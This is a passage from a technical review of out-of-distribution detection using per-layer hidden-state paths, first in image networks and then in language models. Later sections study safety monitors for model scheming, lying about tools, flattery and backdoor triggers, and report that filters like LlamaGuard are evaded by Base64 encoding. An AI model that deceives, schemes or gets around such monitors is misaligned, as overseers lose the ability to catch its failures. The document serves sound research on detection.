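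They start by averaging the vectors z_ℓ of each class c at every layer. The sequence of averages μ_ℓ,c is the class route. For a new image, the method finds the class whose mean is nearest at the final layer, then subtracts that class's route at every layer:

r_ℓ(x) = z_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c.

These residuals describe how the image departs from its class. A small neural network f, trained only on typical images, predicts each residual from the one before it. If σ²_ℓ,i is the average squared error on typical images for the i-th number at layer ℓ + 1, the surprise of the whole path is

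D(x) = Σ_ℓ Σ_i (r_ℓ+1,i − f(r_ℓ)_i)² / σ²_ℓ,i.

Dividing by σ² gives more weight to steps that are easy to predict for typical images. The same predictor handles every step and takes the layer's identity as an extra input. In networks whose stages have different widths, a fixed random matrix first projects all the vectors to the same number of dimensions.

Suppose each layer has only one number:

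| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Typical image | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Its residuals | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual image | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Its residuals | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The predictor has learned that residuals double in the first step and stay the same in the second. It predicts the typical image's residuals exactly, so that image's surprise is 0. For the unusual image, it predicts 1 at layer 2, where the residual is −0.5, and then −0.5 at layer 3, where the residual is 1. Both errors have magnitude 1.5. If the average squared error on typical images is 0.25, each step adds 2.25/0.25 = 9 to the surprise, for a total of 18. Both images end at 5, so a detector that uses only the final layer cannot distinguish them.

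De la Jara and colleagues add the surprise to the score S₀ of an existing detector instead of using it alone. They standardise both scores on typical images, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fit a line a·S₀ + b that predicts the surprise from the existing score. The combined score is

S(x) = S₀(x) + 0.3 · (D(x) − a·S₀(x) − b).

The bracket contains the part of the surprise that the existing score does not predict. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0. An image with an existing score of 1 and a surprise of 3 gets 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.75. If its surprise is 0.5, as the line predicts, its score stays at 1. The formula is still a weighted sum of the two scores, here 0.85·S₀ + 0.3·D.

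The researchers fixed the weight at 0.3 before testing and used it for every network and data set, so the detector is not outlier-calibrated, but it needs class labels for the typical images. In a later check on 17 cases, every weight from 0.1 to 1 improved results on average. Raising the weight above 0.5 helped little more, and higher weights made the worst individual result worse. The method added about a third of a millisecond per image on a modern graphics card.

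### What the divergence identity proves

To explain why a path might help, De la Jara and colleagues use an identity about the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions. Let E be the final state and R the earlier states, and let P and Q be their distributions for typical and unusual images. Then

KL(P(R, E) ‖ Q(R, E)) = KL(P(E) ‖ Q(E)) + average over E of KL(P(R | E) ‖ Q(R | E)).

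The first term on the right measures how much typical and unusual images differ in their final states. The second measures how much their routes differ when they end in the same state, averaged over the final states of typical images. Suppose all images end in the same state, but 90% of typical images and 50% of unusual ones take route A, and the rest take route B. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

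The second term is never negative, so an ideal detector that has the whole path can do at least as well as one that has only the final state. The term is zero if every layer is reversible, because the final state then determines the whole path. Even when the term is positive, a detector trained on limited data may miss the difference or add noise. De la Jara and colleagues state that the identity does not show a gain.

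In theory, a perfect detector could use the first recorded layer alone. The network computes every later state from that layer's state, so the whole path cannot contain more evidence than the first state does. Only tests can show whether the path makes the evidence easier to find.

### Results over 152 comparisons

De la Jara and colleagues tested 38 public networks on five OpenOOD benchmarks. They left out the 38 results for handwritten digits, where detectors were already almost perfect, and compared the remaining 152. They added the surprise score to four detectors in turn. Relative Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ and nearest neighbours use the last hidden layer, while X-Mahalanobis already mixes features from several layers. The table shows how many comparisons improved and the average drop in FPR95 in percentage points.

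| Existing detector | Improved, of 152 | Fall in FPR95 | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 131 | 4.33 | 2.09 | 5.60 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 142 | 8.67 | 5.66 | 10.43 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 106 | 2.69 | 0.64 | 3.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 127 | 8.75 | 5.31 | 10.63 |

The improvement was widespread but largest on the CIFAR benchmarks. With Mahalanobis++, the average fall across the published results for individual networks was 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.3 on CIFAR-100, but only about 1.3 on a 200-class version of ImageNet and 1.6 on the full one. All 76 CIFAR comparisons improved, compared with 55 of the 76 on ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues report that the failures were mainly on the hardest near sets for ImageNet. They suggest that a near outlier often resembles a known class closely enough to follow that class's path through the layers.

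The CIFAR results also differ from most earlier ones because the networks had not learned the CIFAR classes. The researchers took encoders trained on ImageNet or other large collections and used CIFAR images only to compute class routes and fit the detectors.

Detection got worse for some networks. With Mahalanobis++ on the full ImageNet, FPR95 rose from 28.2% to 33.5% for the transformer Swin-B, but fell from 23.8% to 20.8% for ViT-L/16, which already had the lowest value. A developer who has no examples of unusual inputs cannot tell in advance whether detection will improve or get worse. Many of the comparisons also share networks or images, as in the PRISM tests, so they are not independent.

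The gain was smallest for X-Mahalanobis, where only 74 of 152 near-outlier comparisons improved. A likely reason is that the surprise score partly detects evidence from earlier layers, which X-Mahalanobis already uses. De la Jara and colleagues also added the surprise score to a detector based on the density of the whole path. This helped in only 27 of 56 cases with plain image transformers, but in all 68 cases with convolutional networks. However, path density alone often worked badly for convolutional networks, with an FPR95 of around 80% for several of them on ImageNet.

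Adding any reasonable second score might also improve a detector. To check this, the researchers kept Mahalanobis++ and the weight of 0.3, and changed only the score they added. They used 12 networks on CIFAR-10 and the smaller ImageNet:

| Added score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | Average fall in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path surprise | 4.75 | 2.05 | 3.40 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.71 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
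| X-Mahalanobis | 2.10 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Random noise | −0.51 | −1.07 | −0.79 |

Random noise made every result worse, so the combination rule alone does not produce the gain. But Relative Mahalanobis, which uses only the last hidden layer, helped almost as much as the path, and helped more on ImageNet. The two scores provided different evidence, since adding the path to a combination that already included Relative Mahalanobis lowered FPR95 by another 2.71 points and improved 21 of 24 cases.

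Subtracting the class routes helped less in the full detector than in a detector based on the path alone. In the full detector, it lowered the average FPR95 for four networks on CIFAR-10 from 17.7% with the raw vectors to 17.2%. Without a last-layer score, it lowered FPR95 for five large encoders on ImageNet from 46.1% to 38.1%.

### Shuffled images and reordered layers

Calling these sequences paths suggests that successive states belong together and that their order matters. De la Jara and colleagues tested the first idea by predicting an image's residual at one layer from its residual at the previous layer. As a control, they paired each residual with the previous layer's residual from a different image. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

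| Network | CIFAR-10, same image | CIFAR-10, shuffled | ImageNet, same image | ImageNet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, plain transformer | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| CLIP | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| ResNet | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The same image's residual was the better predictor in all 16 combinations of network and data set, and predictions got worse farther ahead. An image's states are therefore linked across layers, even after the method removes what its class has in common. This is partly because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring states share much of their content for both typical and unusual images. The test used only typical images and does not measure how well the method detects unusual ones.

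De la Jara and colleagues trained five kinds of predictor in both directions, and each found it easier to predict an earlier state from a later one than the reverse. They show with a small example that this asymmetry need not reveal anything about the direction of the computation. Suppose one layer holds a standard normal number X, and the next holds both X and X² − 1. A linear predictor can recover the earlier state perfectly because the later state contains a copy of X. In the forward direction, a linear predictor cannot predict X² − 1, so it explains only a third of the later state's variance.

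De la Jara and colleagues report that rearranging the layers into a different fixed order also left performance about the same, though they give no figures for this test. The method therefore does not seem to depend on the network's own order. When the predictor also received the average of all earlier residuals, FPR95 fell by only 0.34 points on average over four networks. Predictors designed for sequences improved detection on some networks and worsened it on others.

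In a test on image classification, classifiers that combined the final layer with evidence from the path beat the final layer alone in 71 of 72 combinations of network and data set, by 4.4 percentage points on average. But using the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves again gave only a small advantage, adding 0.6 to 1.4 points for four of the six networks and making almost no difference for the other two.

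Rearranging the layers in a fixed way can't settle whether their order matters, because a predictor trained on the rearranged layers can learn the new order. A stricter test would give the same states to an equally powerful detector that ignores order. De la Jara and colleagues say this comparison is needed to show that order matters, but they don't report one. They claim only that an image's states are continuous across depth.

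## 2021 to 2026: hidden states of language models

Researchers have applied the same distances and layer paths to language models, often to catch harmful requests or false answers as well as unfamiliar text. These are separate problems. A harmless question in Swahili may be unfamiliar to a model trained mainly on English, a familiar question about a popular myth may get a wrong answer, and a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions may be both familiar and harmful. A distance from typical inputs measures only unfamiliarity, so it catches wrong answers and harmful requests only if they also look unusual.

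### One state for every token and layer

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, so a 500-token prompt produces about 65 million activations. To compare texts of different lengths, a detector needs a fixed-size summary, usually the state of one token or the average over all tokens.

In an encoder such as RoBERTa, every token's state draws on the whole text, and the state of a special token can represent the text. In a model that writes from left to right, a state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last token's state draws on the whole prompt. Averaging the states uses every token but dilutes short unusual passages. If ten of 500 tokens have the value 5 in some dimension and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.1. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues,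 2026) treats this as a central problem for text and uses attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight in the average.

A general-purpose language model also has no fixed set of classes with a mean for each, so detectors often fit a single Gaussian to typical text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses such a detector as a baseline, with its mean estimated from safe prompts. Before inverting the covariance matrix, the detector adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction, which guarantees that an inverse exists. If the variance in some direction is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds about 9 to the squared distance instead of 100. The constant therefore most reduces the influence of the directions in which typical data vary least, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the evidence for detecting house numbers.

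### Values a thousand times the average

Some activations in language models are very large even on ordinary text. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found activations more than 1,000 times the average magnitude in their layer. These occur in a few fixed dimensions, mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In LLaMA2-7B, unusually large weights in the second layer produce them. The activations persist through the middle layers, and values of opposite sign gradually cancel them in the last ones.

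An and colleagues trace these values to the attention mechanism, which lets each token collect information from others using weights that add up to 1. Tokens with extreme activations attract much of the weight but pass on little information, so a model can use these tokens to keep an update small. The extreme values are therefore part of normal operation and not a sign that a text is unusual.

Very large values can still dominate a distance. Suppose a state has one value of 1,000 and 4,095 values of about 1. The large value supplies 99.6% of the squared length, and changing it by 1% affects the Euclidean distance as much as changing 100 of the others by 1 each. Averaging over tokens can also make the distance depend mostly on the length of the prompt. If only the first token has the value 1,000 in some dimension and the rest have 0, the average is 100 for a ten-token prompt and 1 for a 1,000-token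 prompt.

Dividing each vector by its length does not solve this problem for a nearest-neighbour or cosine distance. The vectors (1,000, 3) and (1,000, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.99998, although their second values are opposite. Dividing each dimension by its own spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does, works better if the extreme value is nearly constant, but an extreme value that appears in only some states inflates the spread. When 1% of typical states have the value 1,000 and the rest have 0, the standard deviation is about 99, so a difference of 10 is only a tenth of a standard deviation. Leaving out the first token or using one of the last layers avoids much of this problem.

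### Text classifiers

The Mahalanobis distance works for text classifiers as it does for image classifiers, because both are trained with classes. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues applied it to encoders that sort requests to a virtual assistant by purpose, to catch requests that fit none of the known purposes. In Jelenić and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, the distance clearly beat the softmax probability on average.

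These detectors usually measure the distance at the last layer. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues instead compute a score at every layer and combine the scores without using any unusual examples. They collect each text's scores into a vector, then use an ordinary outlier detector to compare it with the vectors of typical texts. On MILTOOD-C, a benchmark whose tasks have up to 150 classes, this did about as well as choosing the best layer using known outliers. In tests on images by Dadalto and colleagues, however, similar combinations did worse than the last hidden layer alone.

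### Summaries, translations and sums

A model that writes text offers two places to measure, the input and the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues used both in 2022 for summarising and translation. They averaged the final states of the part of the model that reads the source text, and separately those of the part that writes the result. Their score is a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance without classes. It subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to general text from the distance to one fitted to the training data:

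s(x) = d_task(x) − d_general(x).

Suppose a model summarises news. A news article has a distance of 30 from the news data and 50 from general text, so its score is 30 − 50 = −20. A forum post with distances of 45 and 35 scores 10, so it looks more unusual. The input score is available before the model writes anything, so a system can decline the task at that point. Neither the input score nor the output score directly measures whether a summary is good, so Ren and colleagues combined the distance with the model's confidence when deciding which outputs to keep.

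The output score is less useful for arithmetic. Answers are short numbers, and unrelated problems often have the same one, so their final states can lie close together even when the problems come from different sources. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure the path to the answer instead, using its trajectory volatility. If d_ℓ(x) is the Mahalanobis distance at layer ℓ of the average state over the output tokens, the score is

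TV(x) = (1/L) · (|d₁(x) − d₀(x)| + |d₂(x) − d₁(x)| + … + |d_L(x) − d_{L−1}(x)|).

Suppose two problems both have the answer 12. One has distances from the training data of 5, 6, 6 and 5 at successive layers, and the other has 5, 9, 4 and 5. Both start and end at 5, but their volatilities are 0.67 and 3.33. Unlike Dadalto and colleagues' inner product, this score depends on the order of the layers, because it compares each layer with the next. But any input whose distance is the same at every layer, even 20, has a volatility of zero. The method therefore suits cases where the endpoint is uninformative and could fail where distance alone would be enough to detect the input.

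*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures changes between layers, but uses them to detect hidden triggers, phrases that make a tampered model misbehave. It subtracts each layer's state from the next and expresses each change as a z-score. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time on average with this detector. With the best classifier trained on triggered prompts from other attacks, the rate was 5.6%, so labelled examples helped even against an attack left out of training. Both approaches relied mostly on the late layers.

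### Misaligned conversations outside the training data

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and two colleagues built the MOOD benchmark to test whether unfamiliarity can reveal harmful behaviour by the model itself. MOOD appears to be a later version of MAAD, a 2026 benchmark of misalignment anomalies by the same four researchers. A guard model is a second language model that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure.

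They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final hidden layer on safe training conversations and added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Choosing λ and training the guard model both required labelled examples of harm, but none from the seven new kinds. They also tried perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a conversation. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

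| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
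| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7% across familiar and new kinds of jailbreak. Without the familiar kinds, all three averages are lower and the gains are slightly larger. The distance helped on every new kind. In tests with another family of models, the best combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

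Even so, the combined detectors missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. In a plot of the hidden states, familiar conversations lie roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling responses lie near the same line, so the distance does little to help detect them. The tool and code conversations lie farther away, and the distance brought the largest relative gains on them, but a rise from 2.8% to 8.5% is still small. Perplexity did badly on the tool conversations because only a few words in them are unusual. If 490 tokens have an average negative log probability of 2, adding ten tokens that average 8 raises perplexity only from 7.4 to 8.3.

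Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably close the gap. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven new kinds and tested it on the seventh. It did clearly better on hidden tool use and scheming than a set of guard models trained on one new kind each, but the difference was small on most of the other kinds.

The detector also flags harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with the distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering the average share of unsafe conversations caught.

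So few examples can have such an effect because they change the covariance matrix. Suppose 40,000 typical conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 200 away from the mean. Their squared distance in that direction is 40,000. Adding 20 of them to the typical set raises the variance to about 21 and lowers the squared distance to about 1,900. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so this direction no longer makes Swahili conversations stand out. The same change also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, which leaves the guard model to catch them.

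False alarms would be a burden even if the language didn't change. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contained failures like the seven new kinds, the detector that uses the distance would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag 999 safe conversations of familiar kinds.

### Misbehaviour that leaves little trace

A model can misbehave while its hidden states stay close to their usual values. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the prompt looks ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests this on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detectors learn only from trusted prompts, using either the activations or estimates of how much each part of the network affects the answer. No detector worked across all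 the models and tasks.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that, on tasks other than arithmetic, detection worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B. The average states for Alice and Bob were closer together in Llama, although it still clearly gave the wrong answers it had learned for Bob. More flexible density models did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, as did features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis distance is therefore not the only cause of the weak detection.

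Probes trained on labelled behaviour do not need a large distance, but they classify known behaviour rather than detect outliers. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes linear probes for 18 predefined signs of misalignment. They reach an AUROC of 93.5% on test sets whose conversations differ from those used in training, but the signs they detect are still the ones chosen in advance.

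### Unfamiliar prompts to a safety filter

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use how unfamiliar a prompt is to decide when a safety filter needs to learn. Attackers can get past existing filters by disguising their requests. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of a sample of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% after the researchers encoded them in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

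AdaptiveGuard adapts GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's average token state in the second-to-last layer to the nearer of two class means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. A plainly worded harmful request is close to the unsafe mean, so it gets a low outlier score and the classifier has to catch it. If a prompt's distance is above the 99th percentile of the training distances, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates a small part of the classifier's weights.

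The test used 1,050 jailbreak prompts made with ten techniques and 954 ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues report that the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks and that 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. But they also report that it caught 992 jailbreaks, which is 94.5%. Either figure implies that it wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary prompts. That is 3.5% of them, more than the 1% that the threshold would suggest. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

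AdaptiveGuard is outlier-calibrated. Its training included an extra loss that pushed the energy scores of 17,176 jailbreak prompts away from those of ordinary prompts, so the results do not show how well the distance would work without examples of attacks. The ordinary training prompts were also all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks wrap a request in long instructions, so the detector may have partly learned to detect length. One of the ten techniques translates the request into Zulu, and a harmless prompt in Zulu might look just as unfamiliar.

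After detecting an attack, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against that technique, compared with four for LlamaGuard. These tests used only actual jailbreaks. In use, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and treating them as attacks could teach the filter to block ordinary requests.

Another option is to monitor many prompts together. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares the hidden states of a collection of incoming prompts with those of a reference collection known to contain no attacks. The test needs no examples of attacks, but the few attacks in a collection are hard to detect among many ordinary prompts. The same difficulty limited batch tests of image likelihoods.

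### Wrong answers to familiar questions

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, uses changes between layers to predict whether an answer is false. For each token that the model writes, PoP normalises the state ĥ_ℓ at every layer and measures how far its direction changes from the layer before:

δ_ℓ = 1 − cos(ĥ_ℓ, ĥ_{ℓ−1}).

The value is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if the two states are at right angles. PoP passes these values to a small neural network, together with a combination of all the layers' states and the change in that combination since the previous token. The network outputs the probability of a false statement, and a final step averages this over the answer. (The published formula for combining the layers adds a vector of 64 numbers to one of 4,096, so it must leave out a step.)

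PoP is trained on answers labelled true or false, so it is not an outlier detector in the strict sense. It checks whether the changes between layers resemble those that accompanied false answers in training, not whether they are rare. When a false answer comes from a common misconception, the changes between layers can be ordinary.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common false beliefs, PoP reached an AUROC of 75.5% with Llama-3-8B. A separate model that checks the answer reached 74.8%, a method that compares the meanings of five sampled answers reached 74.1%, and a simple probe on the last layer reached 66.1%. Badu held back 15% of the data for testing, or about 123 questions if each supplied one answer. A test set that small gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly four percentage points, so PoP's lead over the two strongest competitors is too small to show that it is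 more accurate. PoP has a clearer advantage in speed, because it slowed the model by 1.2%, while sampling five answers took five times as long.

### A robot that stops making progress

The same approach extends to networks that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied one such network, π₀.₅, in simulation. They averaged its token states at an early layer and trained a linear probe to predict the fraction of the task that remained. The labels came from the timing of successful demonstrations, so training the probe required no failed attempts.

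Their detector compares the predicted fraction remaining, τ, with the fraction expected from the clock:

V(t) = τ − (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the usual length of the task. Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps. At step 60, the expected fraction remaining is 0.40. If the probe reads 0.75, then V is 0.35, which suggests that the robot has stalled.

The researchers created unfamiliar situations by adding noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions to the camera images partway through a run. The table gives AUROCs for single moments and for whole runs. The researchers fitted the detectors on the "known" tasks but not the "new" ones.

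| Detector | Moments, known | Moments, new | Runs, known | Runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress gap V | 79.6% | 83.3% | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.6% | 85.9% | 77.5% | 71.9% |
| SAFE-MLP, trained on disturbed runs | 91.7% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better than the progress gap at recognising disturbed moments but worse on whole runs. SAFE-MLP, which was trained on labelled examples of disturbances, did best on new tasks. On new kinds of disturbance, the progress gap did better than SAFE-MLP on whole runs (96.0% against 89.4%) because it was not trained to detect any particular kind.

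Part of its success on whole runs may come from how long the runs last. Bhardwaj and colleagues score a run by its highest value of V, and V keeps rising after the usual length of the task. At step 150 of a task that normally takes 100 steps, V is 0.5 even if the probe indicates that nothing remains to be done. A failed run that continues until a time limit can therefore get a high score from its length alone.

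The probe's reading also barely changed when the instruction named a different object for the robot to fetch. In a separate test with changed instructions, the robot reached for the original object in all ten runs. If the robot smoothly fetched the wrong object, the probe would therefore show normal progress.
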